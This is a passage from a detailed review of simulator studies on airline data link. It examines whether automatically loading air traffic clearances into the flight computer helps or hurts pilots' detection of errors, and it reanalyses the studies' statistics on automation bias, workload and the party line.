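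The wording of the clearance does not reveal the mistake, because the runway is correct and the altitude is plausible. To find it, the pilot has to look for DIALS on the chart for the localizer approach, or notice that the route leads to the wrong place on the map. If the pilot objects, the controller waits about ten seconds and gives a direct route to FABRY, from which the aircraft can join the localizer properly. If the pilot doesn't object, the controller sends the same correction a few minutes later.

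Hahn and Hansman scored an error as an initial detection if the pilot rejected the clearance before reading it back, accepting it or entering it, for example by refusing DIALS on first hearing it. They scored it as a final detection if the pilot rejected the clearance after doing one of those things, for example after typing in DIALS and seeing the gap. They scored all other errors as never detected. Because the next clearance had to arrive on schedule, a pilot who was slow to notice an error could run out of time, and the researchers warned that this might inflate the number of misses.

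### Which errors the pilots noticed

The researchers planned 180 errors. Simulator faults, scheduling problems and pilots who departed from the procedure reduced this to 163, of which 83 were weather errors and 80 were routing errors. The researchers then left out 28 routing errors in which the route doubled back for no apparent reason, such as a turn towards Hartford for an aircraft about to pass Putnam on its way to Boston. Controllers often give such turns to keep aircraft apart in busy airspace, and one pilot remarked that crews flying into New York "expect anything", so a pilot who accepted one had not clearly made a mistake.

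Some of the remaining 52 routing errors, like DIALS, named a waypoint from the wrong approach. The others sent the aircraft towards the wrong airport. For example, a pilot bound for Washington National was told to expect runway 13, which exists at Harrisburg but not at National.

| Errors | Comparison | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | All 83 | 96% |
| Routing | All 52 | 55% |
| Routing | Automatic loading | 64% |
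| Routing | Typed entry | 42% |
| Weather and routing | Map | 91% |
| Weather and routing | Text | 78% |
| Weather and routing | Voice | 76% |

Pilots missed only three of the 83 routes into bad weather. The detection rate was close to 100% in every procedure, so loading cannot have done much harm here compared with typing. The weather radar image and the programmed route appeared on the same display, so conflicts between them were easy to see. Pilots also regarded keeping clear of storms as their own job.

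Routing errors were harder to detect. Controllers often change routes for reasons that the crew can't see, so an odd route is weak evidence of a mistake, whereas a thunderstorm is always a reason to object. To recognize a routing error, the pilot also had to consult a chart or remember which runways the destination had.

The map helped pilots notice weather errors sooner rather than notice more of them. With the map, they immediately rejected every route into weather. They immediately rejected 52% of these routes with text and 56% with voice, and found most of the others later. The 9% of errors that pilots missed with the map were therefore all routing errors. The published percentages imply that pilots caught about three-quarters of the routing errors with the map and a little under half with text or voice.

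Eight of the nine pilots wanted the text as well as the map. Several found it hard to piece together a clearance from different instruments, and said that details such as a crossing altitude were easy to overlook. Designers have since combined text and map in map previews.

### Why more reviews did not mean better detection

Hahn and Hansman began with the idea that a pilot's awareness depends on how many times the pilot mentally reviews the clearance. Receiving it counts as one review, and reading it back and typing it each add another. On this view, a pilot who does all three should catch the most errors, and a pilot who loads the clearance automatically without a readback reviews it only once and should catch the fewest.

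The results for routing errors did not follow this order. Pilots who typed the clearance caught fewer errors than pilots who loaded it, although typing involved an additional review. Readback seemed to help pilots who loaded and hinder those who typed, but neither effect was statistically reliable. The conference version of the study, *Experimental Studies on the Effect of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* (Hahn and Hansman, 1992), says that readback appears to have value but that the sample was too small for a definite conclusion.

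The researchers concluded that the kind of review matters more than the number of reviews, and that typing may use up attention that pilots need to judge the route. Some of the pilots also gave this freed-attention explanation, saying that automatic loading left them more time to evaluate a new clearance. The researcher in the second seat observed that typed clearances took much longer to process.

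This explanation is plausible, but nobody measured where the pilots looked or what they did with the time they saved. The result could have a simpler cause. A pilot who loads a clearance sees the complete new route on the map almost at once, while a pilot who types it sees the route appear one waypoint at a time. A gap or a detour is probably easier to spot in a complete route. If so, loading helped by showing the route sooner, and a preview of the route would be just as helpful to a pilot who types.

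The runs with the map included too few errors to separate these two possibilities. According to the list of runs in the report's appendix, pilots who had the map and typed the clearance received at most five usable routing errors. With more errors, these runs could have provided a test, because both groups saw the new route before they entered anything. If loading had still produced more detections, seeing the route sooner could not have been the reason.

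### Could the difference be chance?

The report gives 64% and 42% without the underlying counts. The appendix lists 56 runs that could have supplied one of the two clear kinds of routing error, 33 with loading and 23 with typing. Four of these produced no usable result, but the list does not show which four. Only two ways of dividing the remaining 52 errors come close to the published percentages. Pilots caught either 20 of 31 errors with loading and 9 of 21 with typing, or 21 of 33 with loading and 8 of 19 with typing. The calculation here uses the first division, but the second gives almost the same answer.

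Pilots caught 29 of the 52 errors (56%), made up of 20 of the 31 with loading and 9 of the 21 with typing. If the method of entry made no difference, the expected numbers would be about 17.3 with loading and 11.7 with typing. Each result differs from that by fewer than three errors.

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in six (*p* = 0.16). Of the 52 results, 29 were catches and 23 were misses. If 21 results were picked at random to stand for the typed clearances, nine or fewer of them would be catches about one time in ten. The one-in-six figure also counts equally lopsided results in favour of typing, because the researchers would have reported those with equal interest. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only when this probability is below one in twenty.

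The same numbers also give a range for the size of the effect:

- Difference: 0.645 − 0.429 = 0.217, or about 22 percentage points.
- Standard error: √(0.645 × 0.355 / 31 + 0.429 × 0.571 / 21) = 0.138.
- 95% range: 0.217 ± 1.96 × 0.138, or from about −5 to +49 points.

The data therefore fit a very large benefit from loading, no effect, or a small loss. They fit a large loss badly, which may be the most useful finding, because a strong form of the out-of-the-loop explanation would predict a large loss. An experimenter would need about 80 routing errors in each condition, roughly three times as many as this study had, to have an 80% chance of confirming a true difference between 64% and 42%.

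Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the 52 results as if they came from 52 people, when they came from nine. A pilot who checks charts carefully will catch several errors for the same reason. One pilot lost all three of his typed runs with a clear routing error, so his results count only toward the score for loading. If he was attentive, he raised that score without raising the one for typing.

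Hahn and Hansman avoided part of this problem by comparing each pilot with himself and counting how many pilots did better under each condition. They claimed no significant effect of loading but some significant effects of the display, one of which is doubtful. In the worked example in their appendix, six pilots immediately caught more routing errors with the map than by voice, one caught fewer, and two tied. They accepted six out of seven as significant, although their own written rule required more than six. Seven coin tosses give a split at least that uneven one time in eight. The example also credits one pilot with catching three routing errors on the map, although only two of his map runs contained a clear one, so it seems to include the doubling-back routes that the main analysis left out.

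The finding about weather errors does not depend on such details. Pilots immediately rejected every bad route when they used the map, but only about half when they used text or voice, and that difference is too large to attribute to chance.

### What else separated typing from loading

Another problem with the comparison, besides chance, is that the simulator used an ordinary IBM computer keyboard in place of the FMS keypad. Hahn and Hansman acknowledged that this probably made the results for typing worse. Such a keyboard had already caused trouble in Chandra's earlier study. A real 757 has an alphabetical keypad and a button beside each line of the screen, but pilots in Chandra's simulator used a typewriter layout, moved an arrow to the line they wanted and then pressed another key. Some of the older pilots found this so difficult that an experimenter stayed in the cockpit to help.

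An awkward keyboard distracts pilots and also leaves them less time to notice an error. The controller sent the next clearance when the aircraft reached a set point, however long the pilot had taken over the last one, so a pilot who spent an extra minute typing had a minute less to notice the error before the correction arrived. Pilots also lose time to typing in real aircraft, so part of this disadvantage is real, but the keyboard exaggerated it.

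The mix of displays also favoured loading. The researchers tested typing without readback only with voice, so half of the typed combinations used voice and only a quarter used the map. The loaded combinations were divided equally among voice, text and map. Pilots caught many more routing errors with the map, so loading would have had a higher detection rate even if the method of entry had no effect. Based on the detection rates worked out above, the difference in mix alone would produce about 57% with loading and 53% with typing, so it could account for about four of the 22 points.

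In Chandra's experiment, pilots missed slightly more errors with the most automated arrangement, although the same advantages should have helped them there, since it had the map and required no typing on the unfamiliar keyboard. The two studies therefore provide weak evidence in opposite directions. Hahn and Hansman's study deserves more weight because it separated the method of entry from the display and had more pilots, but its figures of 64% and 42% do not establish a benefit.

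Neither study used a normal crew, in which two pilots receive the clearance and one can examine the chart while the other types. That division of work might remove much of the disadvantage of typing, or the pilot who isn't typing might leave the thinking to the one who is. The simulated radio also carried only the pilot's own clearances, so pilots could not use other crews' conversations to judge whether a route made sense. Several of Chandra's pilots said they rely on those conversations near an airport.

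Bad clearances were also far more common than in real operations. They made up two in five amendments in Hahn and Hansman's descents and about one in three in Chandra's, while pilots estimate that they cannot accept 5 to 10% of those they receive in real flying. A pilot who has just met two bad clearances in twenty minutes has good reason to check the next one closely, whether he types it or loads it. Pilots therefore had very little chance to become complacent during ten short descents with so many planted errors.

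## Experiments in which the aircraft's systems carried out the clearance wrongly

An aircraft's systems can carry out a correct clearance wrongly. To find such an implementation error, a pilot has to compare the message with what the systems now contain, just after an action that seemed to complete the task.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) planted three such faults in simulator flights by experienced airline pilots. An altitude clearance and a new radio frequency loaded wrongly, and the aircraft did not carry out a heading change properly. The displays showed each fault, but the pilots had to find it for themselves. They missed 55% of the faults.

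Some of these faults take longer to notice than others. With a wrong radio frequency, the crew finds out on its next call, when the wrong controller answers or nobody does. A wrong altitude can go unnoticed until the aircraft levels off at the wrong height or flies through the right one. The 55% covers all three faults, so it measures how well pilots checked but is a poor guide to how much danger the misses would have caused.

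### No group entered the clearances by hand

Every pilot in this experiment used the automation, so the result cannot show that automatic loading caused the misses. Pilots who set the altitude by hand might have overlooked a wrong value just as often. Skitka's student experiment had an unaided group, which missed far fewer events, but those students were watching gauges and had no clearances to enter.

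A fair comparison of typing and automatic loading would be hard to design, because a loading error can't occur when the clearance is typed. To give two groups the same discrepancy, an experimenter could let one group type the correct altitude and then secretly change it in the FMS, while the other group received the same wrong altitude through a faulty load. If the group that typed caught more of the errors, typing would have helped with detection.

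Even that result would not show which method is safer. The number of errors left in the aircraft is the number introduced multiplied by the share that pilots miss, so a high miss rate alone is not an argument for going back to typing. The numbers in the following example are invented, except for the 55%. Suppose typing puts a mistake into 20 of every 1,000 clearances and pilots miss a fifth of these, which leaves four. Suppose loading puts a mistake into only two and pilots miss 55%, which leaves about one. With these miss rates, loading would leave more errors than typing only if it introduced more than about 36% as many.

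### The false fire warning

The same pilots also received a false engine fire warning, and all of them acted on it. Mosier and colleagues count this as a commission error, but it is more understandable than it sounds, because ignoring a real fire may lead to the loss of the aircraft, while acting on a false warning may only shut down a healthy engine. The risks are rarely so unequal when loading a clearance, and the crew can usually answer STANDBY and take another minute.

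The pilots' memories are more relevant to loading. When they described how they had made their decisions, 67% recalled cues that had not been there. According to Mosier and colleagues, these were cues the pilots expected to see. A pilot who normally compares the loaded altitude with the message may therefore remember doing so even when he didn't. This makes interviews and questionnaires a poor way to find out how often crews check.

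### Accountability, assigned and felt

Mosier and colleagues also tested whether making pilots accountable would lead them to check more. Assigning accountability had no significant effect on performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, described the same pattern among commercial pilots and students. The pilots are probably the ones from the 1998 study, so only the student results are likely to be new. Skitka found a related pattern in the experiment with aided and unaided students. Among 39 students who had the aid, those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and of commission (a stronger correlation, 0.66).

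The evidence does not show that airlines should make pilots feel accountable. The researchers found the link after the fact, by sorting pilots according to the accountability they reported. Conscientious pilots may both check more and be more inclined to call themselves accountable, or pilots who have just checked everything may feel accountable because of it. Assigned accountability, the kind an airline could introduce, made no significant difference.

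### Thirty pilots and eight conflicts

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter tested both kinds of error in one experiment, reported in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001). Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to a series of clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict, which the pilot had to notice to refuse the automation's proposed action or step in afterwards.

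The experiment also varied the conditions under which pilots consented. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, list time pressure, a text or graphic display, and data link "gating", their term for automatic loading. Olson's doctoral dissertation appears to rest on the same experiment, so the three publications should not count as independent confirmations.

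Olson and Sarter call a clearance error a goal conflict and an implementation error an implementation conflict, and they divide each type further. The thunderstorm, CEDES and IOW examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from Olson and Sarter's scenarios.

| Conflict | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The clearance clashes with regulations or with other limits on the flight | A route into a thunderstorm |
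| Impossible goal | The clearance clashes with the aircraft's present state | An instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft |
| Automation does less than expected | Part of the clearance does not take effect | The leg to CEDES loads without the 10,000-foot limit |
| Automation does more than expected | Something else changes as well | A new landing runway deletes the altitude limits on the descent |
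| Automation acts in an unexpected way | The clearance takes effect, but wrongly | The FMS flies to the wrong IOW |

Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected.

The expectation explanation predicts this pattern. Olson and Sarter reached a similar conclusion from the pilots' performance and spoken thoughts during the flights. They concluded that the pilots had trouble forming expectations of what the system would do, and that the system gave poor feedback about what it had done.

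The experiment cannot clearly separate these two causes. An extra change may have been hard to notice because it was unexpected, or because it appeared as a small number on a crowded page. The eight conflicts were spread over five kinds, so each kind had only one or two examples. Thirty pilots are enough to show that a particular conflict was difficult, but one runway change cannot represent every unrequested change that automation might make, however many pilots are tested. A better test would present the same change in the same place on the display, with half the pilots warned in advance that it might happen.

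The effect of time pressure doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations either, because a complacent pilot and a careful pilot who had run out of time would both check less. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) draws on a review of decisions under time pressure, in which hurried people used less information, or used it more superficially, and tended to stick to one strategy. A pilot whose strategy is to check that the new runway is right is unlikely to look for a missing altitude.

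Display format, whether text or graphic, seems to have mattered less. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, names conflict type, time pressure and trust as contributors to poor detection, but not display format. This is weak evidence that format had no effect. But a lack of effect would make sense if the graphic display showed the route from above, because a line on a map looks the same with or without an altitude limit. The map that helped Hahn and Hansman's pilots find bad routes would do little to reveal a fault in the vertical path.

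### A runway change that deletes altitude limits

When a pilot selected a different landing runway, the FMS on the Boeing 757 and many other Boeing aircraft did more than the pilot asked by also deleting the altitude limits stored for the descent. Olson explains that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, for which the old descent would be wrong, and that the FMS has no way to get that information from the pilot. Its designers therefore chose to clear the old limits and let the pilot build a new descent.

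The choice works badly when the new runway is parallel to the old one. Suppose a crew has the BOLDR clearance in the FMS and plans to land on runway 28 left at San Francisco.

1. The FMS holds the limit of 10,000 feet at BOLDR, and the pilots have set 10,000 feet on the autopilot's control panel.
2. The controller changes the landing runway to 28 right, alongside. The rest of the clearance still applies, so the controller expects the aircraft to cross BOLDR at 10,000 feet.
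3. A pilot selects the new runway. The FMS changes the end of the route and deletes the limit at BOLDR.
4. The crew checks the result. The FMS shows runway 28 right, the map shows nearly the same line as before, and BOLDR is still on it. The control panel still reads 10,000.
5. A pilot activates the route. The FMS now calculates a descent to the runway with no requirement to be at 10,000 feet by BOLDR.

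The control panel makes the fault harder to notice. The altitude set there stops the aircraft from descending below 10,000 feet, but does not make it reach that altitude by any particular point. A pilot who glances at the panel sees the right number and may take it as confirmation.

The size of the resulting error depends on the distance from BOLDR to the runway and the angle of descent. If BOLDR is 40 nautical miles from the runway along the route and the FMS plans a steady three-degree descent, or about 318 feet per nautical mile, the aircraft would cross BOLDR at about 12,700 feet, which is 2,700 feet too high. Controllers normally keep aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart vertically, so this aircraft could pass through altitudes that the controller has given to others.

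Every part of this sequence that the crew can easily see is correct. The controller sent a sensible clearance, the pilot selected the right runway, and the FMS followed its design. But the pilots agreed to the new runway without knowing that the change would remove a crossing limit, so their consent gave little protection.

Selecting the new runway on the FMS keypad would delete the limits just as loading it from a data link message does. The case is therefore evidence against automation that makes extra changes without drawing attention to them, and much weaker evidence against loading clearances instead of typing them. Typing might still make the pilot slightly more likely to notice the deletion if it took them through the page where the limits used to be.

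According to Olson, pilots often missed the deletion because they did not check for it. In his simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened an FMS page containing the information needed to detect an error still missed the error. He blames the layout, which crowds the screen with numbers that look alike. The FMS shows only a small part of its data at once, so a pilot has to remember that the information matters and which page it is on, and then pick it out.

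A later survey suggests that airline pilots know about this trap. In *By the Book*, Bhana (2010) asked American airline pilots how often they deliberately check that altitude crossing restrictions are still in the FMS after a runway change or similar event. On a six-point scale from 1 (0–15% of the time) to 6 (86–100%), the average answer was 5.11, where 5 meant 61–85%. When asked how often they check the automation mode, 54% of 276 pilots chose the highest band and about 6% the lowest.

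In these answers, pilots report much better checking than Olson saw in the simulator. They may have learned from experience and training in the years between, but they may also overestimate how often they check, as the false memories in the 1998 study suggest. Even if the answers are accurate, a pilot who opens the page after 80% of runway changes and notices a missing limit 75% of the times he looks will catch only 60% of the deletions. The 75% figure is only a rough estimate based on the simulator results, where pilots had other errors to find.

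### What loading did to pilots' knowledge of their altitude

Automatic loading did have a harmful effect in this experiment, but the reported example is an error in the clearance itself. The controller told the pilots to descend to an altitude that was above the aircraft. Olson reports that pilots were less likely to notice this, and knew less about the aircraft's current state, when the system loaded clearances automatically into both the FMS and the autopilot's control panel. When the aircraft unexpectedly began to climb, some reacted late or treated the autopilot as faulty and tried to diagnose it.

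This is the best support so far for the out-of-the-loop explanation, because it includes the loss of knowledge that the explanation predicts as well as the missed error and the slow recovery. A pilot who sets an altitude by hand has to turn a knob from the old value to the new one, whereas automatic loading changes the number without that step. If the aircraft is level at 17,000 feet and the message says to descend to 19,000, the pilot has to turn the knob upwards to obey an instruction to descend, which may be enough to expose the mistake.

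Hahn and Hansman found the opposite tendency with wrong routes, which pilots caught more often after loading, though the difference could be due to chance. The two results could both be right if loading improves some kinds of knowledge and weakens others. Olson cites their study as evidence that automation can help pilots understand the wider situation, such as the route and nearby hazards, by sparing them the details of operating the system. Noticing the impossible descent depends on one of those details, the present altitude. A pilot who has time to study the map but has lost track of the altitude could be better at rejecting a bad waypoint and worse at rejecting a bad altitude.

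That reconciliation is plausible, but it came after the results. The evidence for harm is also weak, because it comes from one conflict out of eight. If researchers test eight conflicts separately at the usual threshold of one in twenty, chance alone will produce at least one apparent effect about one time in three. The pilots' poorer knowledge of the aircraft's state makes chance a less likely explanation here. An experiment could test the reconciliation by giving the same pilots wrong routes and wrong altitudes, with and without loading.

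### Trust and experience

In Olson's dissertation, pilots with low trust in automated systems did worse at detecting conflicts, as did those with high trust in air traffic control. These results do not fit the idea of complacency as too much trust in automation, which is how it is often described.

The effect of trusting the controller is easy to understand, since a pilot who assumes that controllers know best has little reason to question an odd clearance. The effect of low trust in automation is harder to explain. Perhaps some pilots distrust the FMS because they understand it poorly and it keeps surprising them. They would then also have trouble predicting what it will do with a clearance, and would not know where to look for errors. Missing several conflicts in a row might also have lowered their trust, if they gave their ratings afterwards.

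Skitka's students appear to have behaved differently. The more often they thought the aid gave wrong advice, the fewer errors they made, with correlations of −0.35 for omissions and −0.44 for commissions. (Skitka's discussion describes the opposite relationship, which does not match the signs in the table.) Distrust probably helps only people who know how the system can go wrong. The students had a simple aid and gauges that were always right, so a suspicious student knew exactly what to check, but a suspicious pilot may not know.

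Olson found that pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in their current type of aircraft were less likely than those with fewer or more hours to detect inappropriate behaviour by the data link system. He suggests that they had forgotten parts of their initial training but did not yet have enough experience with the system to make up for it. The study had only 30 pilots, so the groups must have been small and the result needs confirmation. If it holds up, airlines would have a reason to repeat FMS training after pilots' first year or two on a new type.

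### Whether a second crew member helps

Airliners have two pilots, partly so that the second can catch the first's mistakes. Skitka noted in 1998, however, that nearly all early research on automation bias had tested people working alone.

A second person could help by also watching for errors, and people often try harder when others are present. But a partner can be a distraction, and people in groups sometimes leave the work to each other, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people on their own when detecting brief flashes on a screen.

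To find out which effect was stronger, Skitka's group recruited 144 students, who did not have to be pilots. Of these, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They used the same simple flight task and imperfect aid as in the earlier student experiment. In each pair, one student acted as pilot, tracking the target and pressing all the buttons. The other acted as copilot, helping to watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems that stood in for a copilot's other duties.

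On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed the aid's wrong advice 3.25 times out of six. Having a second person did not significantly change either number. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) is the journal version of this experiment.

The experiment found no significant difference, but it was large enough to rule out a big benefit from working in pairs. Suppose that one person misses 43% of the unannounced events. If a partner's misses were unrelated, both would miss the same event 0.43 × 0.43 = 18% of the time. Of the six events, students alone would then miss about 2.6 and pairs about 1.1, which averages to the observed 1.85. This gap of 1.5 events is about four times its standard error of 0.37, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected it. A benefit of half an event could easily have gone undetected.

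The partners must therefore have missed many of the same events, or the copilots must have contributed little. The copilots had arithmetic to do, and they could not respond to an event themselves, so they had to notice it and tell the pilot in time. A trained monitoring pilot has clearer duties. Students taking part for course credit also have less reason to speak up than someone on board an aircraft.

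Skitka also tested three kinds of instruction. Students who were told that they could verify the aid's advice against the gauges and the map followed wrong advice an average of 3.84 times out of six. Those told that they must verify it followed wrong advice 3.31 times, which was not significantly different. Those taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed wrong advice 2.59 times. Adding the word "Verify" to each message from the aid had no measurable effect.

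None of these measures reduced omission errors, perhaps because people can question advice they see on the screen but have no cue to look for an event the aid never mentions. A deleted altitude limit is one such event. An instruction to review the loaded route may therefore help a crew question what is displayed more than it helps them notice what is missing.

In a parallel simulator experiment at NASA, professional pilots all flew in two-person crews, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem. This shows that having two trained pilots does not eliminate such errors. The experiment had no group of pilots flying alone, so it cannot show whether, or by how much, the second pilot reduced them.

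Olson suggests that the second pilot might catch relatively few errors in an automated cockpit because both pilots understand the situation and the automation in similar ways, so they tend to miss the same things. Clearer duties should help if the problem is social loafing, where the second pilot relies on the first. But if neither pilot knows that a runway change deletes altitude limits, both will check only the runway, however conscientious they are.

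He therefore recommends procedures that also draw on people outside the cockpit, such as controllers and airline dispatchers. Because they have different displays and expectations, they should be less likely to miss the same errors as the crew. In the San Francisco case, though, the limit is missing only inside the aircraft. The crew correctly replies WILCO, and if asked for its assigned altitude, it would report 10,000 feet. The controller would have nothing to question until the aircraft was too high to cross BOLDR as instructed.

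## What automatic loading saves in typing errors, time and workload

Automatic loading should prevent typing errors and save crews time and effort. Researchers have measured the time and effort in several simulator experiments, but have mostly assumed that typing errors fall.

### Where the idea came from

Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center initially wanted to relieve crowded radio frequencies and reduce misheard clearances. *A Piloted Simulation Study of Data Link ATC Message Exchange* (Waller and Lohr, 1989) compared voice with data link for nine pilots flying simulated descents into Denver. The clearances did not load automatically. The pilots read each message on a cockpit screen, steered the aircraft themselves and replied with two keystrokes.

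An exchange took about 19 seconds by data link and 8 seconds by voice, although transmission delay accounted for 8 of the 19 seconds. The aircraft did not necessarily respond later with data link, because pilots usually began to carry out an instruction before replying to it. All the pilots reported less work with data link when they were handling communications. When they were flying, the experienced pilots still reported less work, but the less experienced ones reported slightly more, because reading drew their eyes away from the flight instruments.

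The pilots got these benefits from text alone. A study that compares voice with loadable messages therefore can't credit loading with the whole difference.

Knox and Scanlon (1990), in *Flight Tests Using Data Link for Air Traffic Control*, made the comparison in flight, using NASA's Boeing 737. Waller (1992) found that airline pilots spent less total time on communication and data management when data link was connected to the aircraft's other systems.

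Midkiff and Hansman (1992), in *Identification of Important "Party Line" Information Elements*, expected that loading route changes directly into the FMS would leave crews more time to watch for other aircraft. Several airlines already sent the planned route to the flight computer before departure, which saved up to 25 or 30 minutes of typing on a long ocean flight.

### Loading compared with typing the same text

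To isolate the effect of loading, an experiment has to give crews the same text and let only some of them load it. *An Examination of Selected Datacom Options for the Near-Term Implementation* (Johnson, Lachter and colleagues, 2011) came close to this with eight airline crews and four retired controllers. The crews had to find a way through a line of storms on the way to Louisville. On some flights they used voice, on others they received routes that the FMS could load, and on the rest they received routes as text and typed them in.

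People worry about copying mistakes in typed routes because one wrong digit can misplace a point by miles. One sample clearance sent the aircraft to N3945W08635, a position given by latitude and longitude. A pilot who typed N3955 instead of N3945 would move the point ten nautical miles north. The researchers published no count of such mistakes, so the experiment does not show how many loading prevented.

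Automatic loading did save time. Crews answered a controller's loadable clearance only a few seconds later than a spoken one. They took longer to answer a clearance they had to type, generally by less than a minute. Much of this delay probably arose because crews had to enter the route before they could see whether it avoided the storms. The difference between loading and typing was statistically reliable across crews and scenarios, but not across the four controllers.

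Pilots gained little from this saving, because they started 304 of the 427 negotiations by asking for a new route. Controllers took one to two minutes longer to answer these requests by data link than by voice, so data link suits a controller who has a route to send better than a crew that urgently wants one. Pilots rated their workload lowest with voice, higher with loading and highest with typing, and they preferred the methods in that order.

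Loading also did not keep aircraft closer to their cleared routes. Lacher, Battise and colleagues (2011) report in *Issues for Near-Term Implementation of Trajectory Based Operations* that, in the same experiment, aircraft with typed clearances were off their routes less often than aircraft with loaded ones under all four controllers. The differences between the arrangements were not statistically significant overall, but there is a plausible explanation for the tendency. Typed clearances normally began at a point two minutes ahead, which gave the crew time to enter them. The routes that crews requested through the loadable system began at the aircraft's nose, so even a few seconds' delay put the aircraft off the route in the ground computer. The two minutes' notice may therefore have helped aircraft stay on their routes more than automatic loading did.

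### The San Francisco experiment

In the study by Martin and colleagues, the ten crews that received the BOLDR clearance flew each of three arrivals into San Francisco twice. One time, they could load at least part of some route clearances, and the other time they had to enter the same clearances by hand. Each flight had about 16 clearances, some by voice and some by data link.

Crews took an average of 34.2 seconds to acknowledge a data link message and 4.0 seconds to acknowledge a spoken one. The voice figure is surprisingly low, since it is supposed to include both the controller's words and the pilot's readback. Waller and Lohr measured a voice time about twice as long. Data link was clearly slower, but the true ratio may be smaller than these averages suggest.

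Loadable messages took longer to acknowledge than other data link messages, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that crews examined loaded routes more carefully, or spent time working out which parts would load. The difference may also have arisen because the loadable messages were all route clearances, which take longer to consider than a change of speed. The measurement may also have been biased against loading, because it included time spent loading and reviewing a route before the crew accepted the message, but not time spent typing afterwards.

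An earlier experiment by Logsdon (1996) found the opposite. *NextGen Flight Deck Data Comm* (Lennertz, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 2012) reports that Logsdon's pilots acknowledged and entered loadable messages faster than those they had to type, and had less work to do. They also accepted more wrong instructions when the messages were loadable, such as an instruction to climb to an altitude below their current one.

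Martin and colleagues asked pilots every four minutes to rate their workload from one to seven. On two of the three arrivals, average ratings were higher when crews entered the clearances by hand, but not on the third, which was longer and left more time between messages. The largest gap came on the arrival where the expected runway closed and the crew had to switch to another. This pattern makes sense, because typing adds to workload mainly when crews have other tasks to do.

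The difference was statistically significant for captains, but the analysis appears to treat nine captains' repeated ratings as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is. All the pilots nevertheless wanted the loading function, and most believed it reduced entry errors.

### Which errors the researchers counted

Martin and colleagues counted only communication errors, such as a pilot saying 250 knots when the clearance was for 260. Of 920 messages, 57 led to at least one such error and 290 led to at least one question about what the message meant. Errors were more common with voice, but the number of questions did not differ significantly.

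The error count was higher for voice partly because of how errors are detected. Mistakes between the two pilots were about as common with voice as with data link. The extra errors came from exchanges with the controller, many of which were readbacks. Data link has no readback, so the researchers could have missed some misread messages.

Clearances that were long or included an instruction to be carried out later, such as the turn at BOLDR, caused more errors and questions than short, immediate ones. Data link did not remove this difficulty, because a pilot can read the BOLDR clearance on the screen and still be unsure whether the 10,000-foot limit applies now or at BOLDR. Automatic loading could help by turning the words into a route, but only if the whole clearance loads and the crew checks it.

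| Study | What could load | Time measured | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waller and Lohr | Nothing | From the start of the controller's message to the arrival of the reply | No routes to type |
| Johnson and colleagues | Routes, in one of three arrangements | To the first reply, and to the execution of the new route | No count published |
| Martin and colleagues | At least part of some route clearances | From sending the message to receiving the crew's acceptance | Not counted |

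None of these studies measured how many typing errors loading prevents, or how many remained in the parts that pilots still had to type.

### What crews no longer hear

Data link stops pilots from hearing the controller's conversations with other aircraft, which pilots call the party line, whether or not clearances load automatically. Pilots use the party line to learn about turbulence, delays and nearby traffic. It can also help them spot a clearance error, for example when they hear the controller give another aircraft the altitude they were just given.

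In *Airborne Data Link Study Report*, Rehmann and Mogford (1996) measured part of the loss with crews in four linked simulators approaching Raleigh-Durham. When all communication was by radio, pilots recalled an average of three items of information about other aircraft per flight. When 80% of aircraft used data link, they recalled fewer than one. They also answered questions about the surrounding situation about half as often. Most wrote that they feared data link would make it harder to notice controllers' mistakes.

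Knowing less about other aircraft does not always lead to worse decisions. Midkiff and Hansman surveyed airline pilots about which overheard information mattered, then put the most important items into a full flight simulation. Crews acted on some items but showed little or no sign of using others. Whether they used an item depended on how busy they were, how much time they had and whether the matter was immediate. Both the survey and the simulation indicated that this overheard information, known as the party line, matters most on or near an airport, where American controllers still give airborne crews their clearances by voice.

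A quieter cockpit is another benefit. Without the party line, the radio talk between controllers and other crews, the pilots in Waller and Lohr's study lost early hints of a go-around (an abandoned landing) and the chance to check their own clearances against other traffic. But they strongly preferred the quiet and were not sure the lost information was as important. They had little need for the party line because their flights had fairly light traffic and no storms to avoid.

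With data link, the two pilots also no longer hear the controller together. Harvey, Reynolds and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of the Controller-to-Pilot Data Link (Datalink) on Crew Communication*, found that crews had to talk in new ways to make up for this. According to Johnson and colleagues, the pilots in that study talked less with controllers but more with each other, and spent more time communicating overall. Some of the time that data link saves on the radio therefore goes into keeping both pilots informed.

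### Adding synthetic speech to the text

A computer voice that reads each message aloud could give both pilots the clearance at once and let them keep their eyes on the instruments. Lennertz and colleagues tested such a voice with 32 pilots, who flew alone in a Cessna 172 simulator. Each made two flights of about half an hour with 14 data link messages, once with text only and once with text and speech. They read and answered the messages on a tablet strapped to one leg, and flew by hand without loading any clearances into the aircraft's systems.

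Pilots spent an average of 147 seconds looking at the tablet with text only and 127 seconds with speech. The saving of 20 seconds was statistically significant, with a 95% range of about 4 to 37 seconds.

Speech may also have helped pilots with one delayed instruction, "At Ormond VOR climb to 3,000" (Ormond VOR is a radio beacon). With text only, three pilots climbed immediately and four failed to climb at the beacon, compared with one case of each error with speech. The drop from seven errors to two narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), and each pilot received only one such clearance per flight, so the benefit is promising but unproven.

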